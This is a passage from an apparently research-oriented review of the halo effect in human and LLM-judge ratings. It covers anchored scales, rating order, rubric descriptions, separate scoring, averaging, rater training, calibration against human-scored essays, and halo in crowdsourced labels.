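Anchored scales did worse than hoped in comparisons with plain scales. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* tested one of Smith and Kendall's scales outside its original setting, against a simpler scale marked only with numbers. Raters agreed slightly more on the anchored scale and were slightly more confident in their ratings, but with the simpler scale they were less lenient and better at telling employees apart. The study suggests that an anchored scale may be less useful in a new workplace, where the raters did not help develop it and some of its examples may not fit.

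Some comparisons found slightly less halo with anchored scales, while others found no advantage. Landy and Farr (1980) reviewed this work in *Performance Rating* and concluded that decades of research had produced little improvement on the plain scale. The differences between formats were small and inconsistent, and anchored scales take much more work to build. Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on comparing formats and thought researchers should instead study how raters observe, remember and judge people.

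Even the favourable results are hard to interpret. If supervisors rate the same employees on both scales, the true correlation between the traits doesn't change, so a lower observed correlation on the anchored scale could come from less halo or from more noise. A confusing scale could therefore appear to produce less halo than a clear one.

Landy and Farr's conclusion fits the later finding of Lance and colleagues that halo comes mainly from a general impression. Supervisors have usually had months to develop that impression before they open the rating form.

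### Rating order in people

Supervisors usually rate one employee on every trait before moving on to the next employee. They are often advised to rate everyone on one trait before starting the next trait instead. They then compare employees with each other on, say, punctuality, and have less reason to make one employee's ratings consistent across traits.

In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, Kim (2020) had four experienced teachers of English as a second language score 33 essays by Asian learners of English for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. Each teacher scored only one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions, and Kim shuffled the essays each time. The correlations between criteria ranged from .23 to .61 and averaged .39.

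Eleven newly trained raters later scored 30 of the same essays, but finished all four criteria for each essay before going on to the next. Their average correlations were between .74 and .79.

The difference is large, but it isn't a clean test of the advice, because Kim used the experts to check the essays, not as an experimental condition, and they had much more experience than the new raters. Random noise explains only a little of the gap. Agreement within each group suggests that an individual expert's scores were somewhat noisier, but that would lower a correlation of .76 to about .66, not .39. Kim also deliberately chose essays whose existing scores were uneven across the criteria, so the true correlations were probably modest. The new raters' high correlations therefore look more like halo, whether it came from their inexperience or from the way they scored.

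#### The order of the criteria

Kim's experiment varied the order of the criteria. The new raters, Korean graduate students and teachers of English, scored the essays in three sessions: one with the criteria in the standard order (content, organization, vocabulary, language use), one in reverse order and one in random order. Different groups did the sessions in different orders. The online form showed one criterion at a time and didn't let raters go back to change a score.

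| Order of criteria | Average correlation | Separation index | Raters flagged for halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | .76 | 4.68 | 4 of 11 |
| Reverse | .79 | 4.36 | 2 of 11 |
| Random | .74 | 6.44 | 3 of 11 |

The separation index is roughly the number of distinct difficulty levels that the ratings reveal among the criteria, and halo tends to lower it. Kim concludes that random order slightly reduced halo in the group as a whole. The standard and reverse orders both put similar criteria next to each other, with content beside organization and vocabulary beside language use. Kim suggests that the impression from one rating spreads to a similar criterion rated next.

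The evidence that rating order affects halo is thin. The average correlations differed by at most .05 between orders, and reverse order had the highest correlation but the fewest flagged raters. Two raters were over the threshold in all three sessions, so for these essays the rater seems to have mattered more than the order. Scores for content and organization still correlated at .86 in random order.

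Some of that overlap may come from the rubric. The top level for content requires thorough development of the thesis, and the top level for organization requires a clear thesis statement. If Kim had asked a second group to match these phrases to their criteria, as Smith and Kendall did with incidents, the group might well have mixed them up.

Order may also affect which criteria raters take seriously. Kim cites an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim in which raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the form and least at the rightmost. As an alternative to shuffling, Kim recommends scales made up of a series of yes-or-no questions, so that raters don't know the score until the last answer. Checklists for LLM judges have a similar structure.

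### Level descriptions in prompts for LLM judges

LLM judges can use behaviorally anchored scales too. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o rated feedback on six criteria, with definitions and examples for each. It scored each piece of feedback in a separate call, to keep one text from affecting another's scores. But each call returned all six scores together, so one criterion's score could still affect the next.

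Essay rubrics more often describe each level in general terms, as Kim's does. To test whether such descriptions help, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave five open-weight models either the full descriptions or only the names of the traits and the scale. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B:

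| Essay collection | What the model scored | Names only | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | .533 | .601 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | .321 | .235 |
| DREsS | Three traits | .414 | .394 |

The full descriptions improved the overall score for all five models. For trait scores, the names alone did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and collection, and the descriptions did better in two. On ELLIPSE, Llama's agreement on cohesion fell from .566 to .412 when it got the descriptions. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits impose too many constraints at once.

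*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports the opposite result on essays from the original ASAP collection. When the researchers replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one, Llama 4's overall agreement on one set fell from .638 to .561. It is hard to say why the two studies' results differ, because they used different models and essays, and the second normally included three examples in the prompt.

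Neither result shows whether halo decreased. A judge might give an essay the same score for every trait, and better descriptions could make that score more accurate. Agreement with humans would rise, but the traits would be as hard to tell apart as before.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured other outcomes of using more detailed criteria, on conversations from the TopicalChat dataset. The criteria made scores less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but hardly improved a measure of how reliably the judges told texts apart. That measure does not capture halo, which concerns how well judges distinguish traits.

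The most direct evidence is still Hu and colleagues' older test of GPT-3.5, in which more detailed definitions reduced the confusion between traits but didn't remove it. A study of current models could adapt the design of *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), in which six judges regraded the same answers after the researchers removed the criteria and levels from the rubrics. It could have judges score several traits and compare the correlations between those scores with and without the criteria and levels.

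Landy and Farr's view that format hardly matters may not hold for LLM judges in other respects. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted when the researchers changed the order of the rubric levels or the score labels. It recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. A supervisor would probably rate an employee about the same whether the top level was called 5 or V. These changes affected how stable and accurate the LLM judges' scores were, but greater accuracy does not necessarily make scores more independent.

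### Three trials of separate scoring

Separate scoring goes further than any change to the rubric, because the judge rates each trait in its own call.

Sunkavalli tested separate scoring on 125 of the Portuguese exam essays with the six cheapest judges in the audit, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. Scoring the five competencies separately took 3,750 calls. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median was .31 with joint scoring and .16 with separate scoring.

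The trial was fairly small and not preregistered, but both conditions used the same essays, judges and competencies, so real differences between the essays can't explain the drop. This avoids the problem that made Sunkavalli's comparison with human raters so uncertain.

Noise might explain part of the drop in correlations. In joint scoring, a judge that happens to give a high first score may keep scoring high for the rest of the response, so one random event raises all five scores. Separate scoring has the benefit of removing this link, since each score varies independently. But if separate calls also made each score more erratic, the correlations would fall further even if the judge were no better at distinguishing the competencies. Researchers could test this by repeating the separate calls several times and comparing the averages.

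Feuer and colleagues tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately on Arena-Hard Auto, but not completeness or safety. The tested models' scores changed dramatically compared with joint scoring, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the problems they found are not artifacts of scoring all the traits at once.

This conclusion is partly right. Joint scoring ranked the models in nearly the same order on every trait. If separate scoring hardly changed those rankings, they must still be similar across traits, so the judge's earlier scores in the same response can't be the main reason for that similarity. But the tested models differed so much in ability that almost any sensible method would rank them in a similar order. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether separate scoring helped the judge distinguish correctness from style within a single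 answer.

In the third and largest trial, Rao and Callison-Burch had three fast, low-priced judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) score nine sets of human-labeled texts using both methods. For each judge and each set, they compared how often the verdicts from each method matched the human labels. The two methods were about equally accurate (within five percentage points) in 16 of the 27 comparisons, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a significant difference.

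Two of those four favored joint scoring and two favored separate scoring. Joint scoring was more accurate on essays by English learners, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Separate scoring was more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from an online forum, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. Only the two gains for joint scoring stayed significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

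At least part of the improvement from joint scoring on the essays came from Luna scoring less severely. Its scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels with separate scoring and 1.05 levels below with joint scoring. Joint scoring raised Luna's accuracy from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but lowered it from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

Halo could produce this pattern. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored the same collection's cohesion much less harshly than its grammar or vocabulary. If Luna does too, joint scoring may have pulled its trait scores closer together, which would lower the cohesion scores and raise the others. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this or include correlations between the traits in their analysis.

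Separate scoring changed the verdicts, even where accuracy stayed about the same. Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods in 24.3% of cases. Some of that is randomness, but when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the joint requests for a tenth of the texts, only 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed. The gap was similar for DeepSeek and smaller for Gemini. The two methods were run eight days apart, so changes to the models in between could also have contributed.

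Separate scoring used 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges write out their reasoning and explanations for each criterion either way.

#### Why the results are compatible

The three trials measured different outcomes, so their results on whether separate scoring works can differ without contradicting each other. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a judge's errors on different traits correlate, Feuer and colleagues measured how the tested models rank, and Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often individual verdicts match human labels. The correlation between errors can change a lot without affecting the model rankings or the agreement with human labels.

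Suppose twenty essays by one writer all deserve a 3 for grammar and a 3 for argument. In joint scoring, a judge gives ten of them a 4 for both traits and the other ten a 3 for both. In separate scoring, the judge gives ten essays a 4 for grammar and ten a 4 for argument, but only five get a 4 for both. Separate scoring lowers the correlation between the grammar and argument scores from 1 to 0, but in both cases half of the scores are correct, the average is 3.5, and the writer ranks above another whose essays average 2.5.

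Reducing the halo doesn't necessarily improve feedback. In this example, separate scoring removes the halo but doesn't make any trait score more likely to be right. Joint scoring gives ten students scores that are too high on every trait. Separate scoring spreads the same number of mistakes over more students, and ten of them see a difference between their grammar and their argument that doesn't exist.

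Halo in the human labels complicates the third outcome further, because a judge with less halo could then match them less often.

### What a fresh call removes

Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes the judge's earlier scores from its context, but the judge still reads the same essay. If fluent prose raises every score, it will do so whether the judge gives the scores in one call or in five.

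Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a separate prompt for each trait, but it still confused the traits. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside small base models, which they say may reflect the models, the halo in human ratings or both. They recommend checking that a judge's traits can be controlled independently before treating each one as meaningful on its own.

Sunkavalli's trial supports the conclusion that the shared response contributes to the halo in these judges' joint scoring. It doesn't show that half of the halo comes from the shared response and half from the text, because the remaining .16 may also include the effect of noise and real connections between the competencies that the statistical model didn't remove.

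No experiment on people could separate the two sources so neatly. Kim's experts waited a week between criteria, and with 33 essays on the same topic they may have forgotten most of their scores. But a rater who remembers an essay as the badly spelled one still has their old impression, and even a rater who has forgotten it has read it before. Researchers can instead assign a different person to each trait, as in the design Eckes and Jin describe. This removes the effect of memory, but people also differ in severity and taste, which also lowers the correlations. An LLM judge is the same rater in every call, and it has no access to its earlier scores unless the developers put them in the prompt.

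Reducing the impression itself would require changing what the judge reads. For example, a judge that scores an essay's use of sources could get only the list of references and the sentences that cite them. This would work for a few traits, but hardly for coherence, which depends on the whole text.

### Averaging over calls and judges

Developers often run a judge several times and average the scores. This reduces random noise but not halo, because the same text tends to produce the same bias in every run.

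Averaging can even raise the correlation between traits. In the example with a true correlation of .30, a halo of .5 and a noise variance of 1, one call gives an observed correlation of .44. Averaging four calls reduces the noise variance to .25, and the correlation rises to

(.30 + .81 + .25) / (1 + .81 + .25 + .25) = .59

With many more calls it approaches .66. The judge hasn't become more prone to halo. There is just less noise to hide it.

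Joint scoring is a partial exception. A judge may be generous on all traits in one run and strict on all of them in the next, and averaging across runs removes these shared swings. It does not remove tendencies that the judge shows in every run.

Sunkavalli's results also show limits to how much averaging can improve accuracy. Nine of the twelve judges gave fairly consistent scores after one call and the other three after two, so little noise was left to remove. But on three of the four English essay sets, the best judge's error after averaging three calls was still larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters.

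Averaging the scores of different judges is more promising, because their impressions may differ. Suppose again that the true correlation is .30 and the halo is .5, but that there is no noise and each judge's impression is a private taste unrelated to the quality of the text. One judge's scores then correlate at .44. Averaging five such judges lowers the correlation to (.30 + .05)/1.05, or .33, close to the true value. But if the judges all have the same impression of each text, the correlation stays at .44 however many are averaged.

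Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five LLM judges from three companies score the same answers for *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. The judges' scores correlated at .919 on average, although the most lenient judge scored up to 8.2 percentage points higher than the strictest. Averaging the scores would smooth out such differences in leniency, but those differences don't create halo. Competent judges should agree about which answers solve a problem, so the high correlation isn't evidence of a shared halo.

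Agreement on wrong answers is more worrying. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, when a decision model (a judge that returns only probabilities) was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. With joint scoring, the median verdict of the three LLM judges was less accurate than the best single judge on all nine sets of texts. The gap was largest on the learners' essays, at 14.7 points, because Gemini was much more accurate there than the other two judges, which could outvote it.

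The judges may share these errors for reasons other than halo, such as all reading a criterion more strictly than the human raters did. To measure how much halo they share, researchers could take texts with known trait scores and correlate one judge's errors on grammar with another judge's errors on argument. If that correlation is close to the one between a single judge's errors on the two traits, adding more judges will do little to reduce the halo.

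## Trials of rater training and its counterparts for LLM judges

Since better rating forms had helped little, psychologists tried training the raters. Rater error training warns raters about halo and similar errors and tells them to avoid the rating patterns associated with them. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters shared definitions of each trait, then has them practice rating and gives them feedback on the correct scores. Developers of LLM judges have rough equivalents of both, such as a warning in the prompt or scored examples.

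### What happens in the training sessions

*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compares the two kinds of training and includes the trainer's script for each. The raters were 108 psychology students, in groups of 12 to 15. Both sessions lasted 90 minutes and used the same two practice videotapes, in which a manager talks to a difficult subordinate. The students rated each manager from 1 to 7 on five traits, such as resolving conflict and establishing rapport.

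In error training, the trainer told the students that the manager they were about to see was very good. After they rated him, the trainer wrote their scores on a flipchart, looked for anyone who had given high scores on everything, and asked them why. The trainer then explained halo and told the group to "try not to form a general impression when rating others". The students also heard about raters who use only the middle of the scale. After the second tape, they discussed the errors of comparing one manager with another and being too lenient or too strict.

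The first manager suited this lesson because his performance was uneven. Experts had given him 6.08 for developing the subordinate but 3.31 for structuring the interview. The second manager was poor at everything, with expert scores between 1.50 and 2.79. A student who rated him low on every trait was accurate, but those ratings had the pattern that the trainer had just described as halo.

The trainer in the other session didn't mention halo. Pulakos called this session "rater accuracy training", and later researchers classify it as frame-of-reference training. The trainer described what good, average and poor managers do on each of the five traits. A manager who is good at developing a subordinate, for example, suggests a suitable course and sets dates to discuss progress. The students watched the first tape for such behaviour, rated the manager, and discussed which behaviours they had counted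 and how good each one was. The trainer used the experts' scores to steer the discussion but didn't read them out. The group then repeated the exercise with the second tape.

*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes the original proposal for frame-of-reference training, which was mainly for raters with unusual standards. Raters discuss what the job requires, score three short accounts of outstanding, average and unsatisfactory work, and write down their reasons. The trainer then gives them the correct scores and the reasons for them, and the group discusses any differences. In Stamoulis's own experiment, frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, but there was no sign that raters with unusual standards gained more than others.

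### Less halo without more accuracy

The simplest error training was a five-minute lecture. In *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error on Reliability and Validity*, Borman (1975) advised 90 low- and middle-level managers not to let an overall impression of a person lead them to give similar scores on every trait. According to Stamoulis, the managers' ratings showed significantly less halo after the lecture, but their correlation with reference scores did not clearly change. The reference scores came from the managers' own ratings before the lecture, which made them a weak test of accuracy.

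Longer training had more lasting effects on rating errors. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975), Latham, Wexley and Pursell randomly assigned 60 managers to a workshop, a group discussion or no training, and tested them with videotaped job candidates six months later. The workshop, which included practice and feedback, reduced halo and other errors more than the discussion did, but the trial did not measure accuracy. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman adapted the workshop for 123 students and measured their accuracy against expert ratings of videotaped performances. The training again reduced halo but did not improve accuracy.

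In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence found that students who received error training rated less accurately than untrained students, as Stamoulis reports. Bernardin and Pence thought that the training mainly taught raters a new habit of giving lower and more varied scores. Another group spent 45 minutes discussing the traits and examples of good, medium and poor performance, but didn't practise. This group was more accurate than the error-trained group but no more accurate than the untrained one.

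The table shows how halo can seem to disappear while the ratings stay just as inaccurate. Each pair of numbers gives an employee's scores for initiative and job knowledge.

| Employee | True scores | Rater with halo | Same rater after a warning | Rater with shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 6, 5 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 6 |
| C | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 |
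| D | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Correlation between traits | 0 | 1 | 0 | .80 |
| Average error | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rater with halo gives each employee the same score for both traits. After the warning, the rater still has only an overall impression, but tosses a coin to decide which trait to raise by a point and which to lower. The tosses happen to give the right result for A and B and the wrong one for C and D. The correlation falls to its true value of 0, so the rater looks free of halo, but the average error is still one point. The rater with shared standards has an average error of half a point, even though the correlation of .80 looks like serious halo.

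Pulakos's results are quite similar to this invented example. Pulakos randomly assigned the students to error training, frame-of-reference training, a combined session of the same length, or no training. The students then rated six new tapes.

| Training | Excess correlation between traits | Average distance from expert scores | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .50 | 1.33 | .68 |
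| Error training | .05 | 1.22 | .77 |
| Frame-of-reference training | .40 | 0.92 | .84 |
| Both | .11 | 1.06 | .77 |

The excess correlation is how much the correlations between a student's trait ratings exceeded the true ones, on a transformed scale that stretches high correlations. The last column, converted back from that scale, measures how well the students' scores on each trait tracked the differences between the six managers.

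Error training removed nearly all the excess correlation, while frame-of-reference training left most of it. Yet the students with frame-of-reference training were the most accurate on both measures. They also stopped rating too leniently, but the students with error training did not. However, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on only three of the five traits, perhaps because the examples for the other two were vaguer.

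In Pulakos's study, error training had no effect on how far ratings were from the expert scores, but the error-trained students were significantly better than the untrained ones at telling the managers apart on each trait. The abstract's statement that error training had no effect on accuracy is therefore true only of the first measure. The warnings may not have caused the difference on the second, since the error-trained students had practised with the scales and the untrained students had never used them. The comparison between the two kinds of training is fairer because both trained groups rated the same practice tapes.

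Adding error training to frame-of-reference training made the students worse at telling the managers apart. Several said they had deliberately spread out their scores to avoid the errors, even though they would have preferred to give some managers more uniform scores. But the combined session also contained twice as much information, so the students may have had too much to take in.

Frame-of-reference training teaches the experts' standards and then counts agreement with the experts as accuracy, so it could pass on any halo in the experts' ratings. This is less of a worry for Pulakos's tapes than for most, because the scripts were written to match a planned score for each trait, and the experts' ratings usually correlated with the planned scores at about .93.

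#### Reviews and exceptions

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed the trials quantitatively and treated halo and accuracy as separate outcomes, alongside leniency and the accuracy of raters' observations. Their review also covered training that teaches only the traits and training that teaches raters to observe behaviour. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the review with over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

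Pooled results also show why removing halo is a poor way to increase accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found that measures of halo, leniency and similar errors had an average correlation of only .05 with measures of accuracy. Choosing raters with low halo scores would therefore do little to improve accuracy.

Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work either. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already agree on what a good knot looks like, which would leave them with less to learn than students rating managers.

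It is also unclear how much the shared definitions contribute. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) used a stricter control group to separate the effects of the training's parts. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback strengthened this effect. The lessons about standards increased agreement among raters but did not further improve their accuracy. This could explain why, in Bernardin and Pence's trial, the group that discussed examples without practising did no better than untrained students.

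Telling raters to avoid halo can lower the correlations between traits without making the ratings more accurate. Frame-of-reference training usually does make ratings more accurate, but practice and feedback may explain much of the gain.

### Warnings in the prompt

A prompt that tells an LLM judge not to let one trait influence another is a very short form of error training. The Arena-Hard Auto prompt included such a warning, and scores for most pairs of traits still correlated above .93. Feuer and colleagues did not test the prompt without the warning, so their result doesn't show whether it helped. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of instruction when they asked older LLM judges to check that they had applied only the right criterion. The check generally had no significant effect on how much the judges confused the traits.

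Even if a warning lowered the correlations between a judge's scores, the judge might only be spreading the scores apart, without rating more accurately. It can spread them apart, as Pulakos's students did, when it scores all the criteria together, but not when it scores each criterion separately without access to the other scores.

A good test would include both uneven texts and texts that are equally strong or weak on every trait, like Pulakos's second manager. If the warning helped the judge assess the traits separately, its scores should vary more across traits on the uneven texts and stay similar on the even ones. If they spread out on both, the judge has probably just learned to avoid giving similar scores.

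Chen and colleagues define a good rubric as one that divides quality into independent units. This is sensible advice, because overlapping criteria can lead the judge to count the same strength twice. But accurate scores on well-separated criteria may still correlate. Prompting a judge to give different scores on different criteria would therefore repeat the main mistake of error training.

### Trait definitions and scored examples

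Trait definitions in an LLM judge's prompt resemble the lessons on standards in frame-of-reference training. Scored examples are more like the practice with feedback, except that the judge reads the correct scores without first scoring the examples itself.

Kucia and colleagues found that giving the judge full trait descriptions mostly lowered the agreement between its trait scores and human scores, perhaps because the descriptions made it stricter. Llama 3.1 70B scored essays by English learners on a scale from 1 to 5. Its cohesion scores were on average 0.12 points below the human scores when it had only the trait names, and 0.55 points below when it also had the descriptions. For phraseology, the gap below the human scores grew from 0.74 to 1.07 points. For grammar, the model became slightly less strict but used a narrower range of scores.

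A description such as "flexible and effective use" of sentence structure doesn't specify how flexible an English learner's sentences must be to get a 5. Scored examples could give the judge that standard by showing how human raters applied the description. Kucia and colleagues included no scored examples in their prompts and note that their conclusions may not hold for prompts that include them. They also didn't measure halo.

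The choice of examples in the prompt probably matters. If every example has similar scores for all traits, the judge may treat the traits as always going together. An essay with a strong argument and poor grammar would show that they can differ. But if all the examples are uneven, the judge might give uneven scores to every essay, so it would be better to include both kinds.

Researchers could repeat Hu and colleagues' experiment with and without examples to test whether the examples reduce halo. They should also check the judge's accuracy on each trait.

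### Fine-tuning a judge

Fine-tuning is the closest counterpart to practice with feedback. It trains an existing model further, here on texts that already have scores for each trait. The model predicts a score, and the training procedure compares it with the correct score and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The procedure may repeat this thousands of times, far more practice than any manager gets in a workshop.

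Training a model to be a judge does not guarantee that it will separate the traits. Prometheus confused them badly in Hu and colleagues' test, but it was trained on GPT-4's output, not on ratings by carefully trained people. The system that Walsh and Ivan tested used ratings by trained people, but they reported only one score per response.

Neither study compared the same model before and after training, which would be the cleanest test of fine-tuning. That comparison would need labels with little halo, because fine-tuning would otherwise train the judge to reproduce it.

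### Calibration against human-scored essays

Statistical calibration corrects a judge's scores without changing the judge. The developer has the judge score some anchors, which are essays that people have already scored. If the judge's scores are on average 100 points lower than the human scores, the developer adds 100 points to all its later scores. This resembles the part of frame-of-reference training that corrects leniency or strictness, though that training does so by teaching the rater.

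In an exploratory part of the audit, Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Portuguese exam essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the judges' typical error (the root mean square error) on essays left out of the calibration.

| Calibration | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Add the average difference | 30 | 162 |
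| Add the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread of scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors gave most of the improvement, and another 90 reduced the error by only seven points. The most flexible method did worse than the simpler ones because it fitted chance features of the anchor essays. None of the methods brought the error close to zero. They removed the judge's severity, but not its disagreements with the human scores on particular essays. Some of these disagreements may be the human raters' mistakes, since each essay had only one set of human scores.

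The practical benefit can still be large. Measured against the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Calibration with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so it was still wrong about roughly a quarter of the essays.

Severity can also depend on essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on the better essays relative to human raters, while on another set the pattern was reversed. Adding the same number of points to every score cannot correct severity that varies with quality.

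#### Calibration and the correlations between traits

Sunkavalli calibrated total scores and did not report residual halo afterwards. Adding a constant to every score for a trait, or multiplying the scores by a positive number, does not change that trait's correlation with another trait. The two simplest methods would therefore leave halo unchanged, apart from small rounding effects, even if a developer applied them to each trait separately.

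Separate calibration for each trait would still make feedback less misleading. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the trait names, it scored grammar 1.04 points too low on average but cohesion only 0.12 too low. A student equally good at both would have seen a gap of nearly a point and might have concluded that their grammar was weaker. Kucia and colleagues suggest correcting such differences with small sets of human-scored essays. Detecting the bias took only five essays for grammar but 70 to 85 for cohesion, and estimating the size of a bias precisely takes more essays than detecting it.

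To reduce halo, a correction would have to use the scores for the other traits. In the earlier example with a halo of .5 and no noise, the general impression is the rescaled sum of grammar and argument. The judge's argument score is then 1.31 times the true level of argument plus .31 times the true level of grammar. If we measure both scores from their averages, we can recover the true level exactly:

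argument = .81 × (rated argument) − .19 × (rated grammar)

The negative weight on grammar subtracts what good grammar had added to the argument score. A regression on anchor essays with accurate trait scores could estimate these weights.

This would work much less well in practice. Noise in the scores would make the correction imperfect, and highly correlated traits would make the weights unstable, as they were in the regressions on students' exam answers. The correction also can't remove an impression that comes from something the judge doesn't score, such as the length of the essay. If the human anchor scores contain halo, the regression would tend to reproduce it.

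### When the judge changes

People forget their training, but *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) found that raters given frame-of-reference training gave ratings closer to the experts' than a control group did, when tested immediately afterwards and again after two weeks without using the training. Organisations still can't assume that training will last for years. An LLM judge receives the same instructions before every essay, so it can't forget them between essays. However, while some managers will ignore bad training, a bad instruction to an LLM judge affects every essay.

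The same instructions may affect a new version of the model differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and average scores shifted in all five.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

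An old calibration can make such a change worse. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average, so a developer might add 148 points to its scores. Nova 2 Lite scored them only 23 points too low, and the same correction would make its scores 125 points too high. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without recalibrating would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. In Sunkavalli's simulations, calibrating each version on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, and 95% of the individual calibrations were within 13 points.

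Keeping the old version is not always possible. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones.

Changing the prompt can also invalidate a calibration. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges' order of severity stayed nearly the same, but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five trait scores made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

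Developers can detect most of these shifts by having the old and new versions score the same essays. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version changes. Detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus models required about 100 essays.

This test would not detect a change in halo, because it uses only average scores. Residual halo, for example, was .25 for Nova Lite but .49 for Nova 2 Lite. Twenty essays would also be too few to measure such a change reliably, since a single correlation of .25 would have a standard error of about .2, almost as large as the difference between the two models. Averaging over several pairs of traits would help, but developers who want to monitor halo will probably need more essays and will have to compare trait scores as well as totals.

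## Whether LLM judges inherit halo from human-labelled data

Many LLM judges learn from ratings by people, who are prone to the halo effect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) concludes that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations "inevitably inherit" the biases in those evaluations. A judge inherits halo only if the human labels contain it and training passes it on. Halo could also come from another source, so finding it in a judge doesn't show where it came from.

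### Halo in crowdsourced labels

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found early evidence of halo in the kind of labels developers use for training. They paid crowdworkers to check 900 texts, mostly by language models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevance. As an attention check, they sometimes showed a text that the same model had written for a different request. Workers should mark such a text as irrelevant, but it is no more likely than the others to contain false statements or contradict itself. The instructions told workers to judge facts independently of the request.

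The workers nevertheless reported more factual errors and more contradictions in the misplaced texts, though not more repetition or formatting errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly judged each response as a whole and then expected the bad ones to contain errors. Some workers may instead have misread the texts as describing what was requested. For example, "It holds 1.7 litres" could be true of the kettle in the text but false of the blender in the request. This misreading wouldn't explain the extra contradictions, which depend only on the text.

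In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in an assertive or a cautious tone. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the texts and compared their error counts with the workers'. The workers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the workers reported more. The researchers concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Complicated language hardly changed the workers' counts of factual errors.

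Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at .68. Different workers gave the two ratings, so the correlation cannot come from workers trying to keep their own ratings consistent. Good texts may be more assertive, but if the correlation comes from workers' impressions of the texts, many workers must share those impressions.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) tested whether rating several criteria together changes the labels. Crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Some tasks covered only one criterion and were released on different days, while others covered all five at once.

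When workers rated all the criteria at once, their scores for the same text became more alike. The average variance across criteria fell from .538 to .338 for the reviews and from .558 to .404 for the profiles. Workers also used the ends of the scale less, which would reduce all variance. But the variance across texts fell by only 21% for the reviews and 11% for the profiles, compared with 37% and 28% across criteria, so avoiding the ends of the scale probably explains only part of the change. Separate sessions may also have added some variation, because a worker could be more generous on one day than on another.

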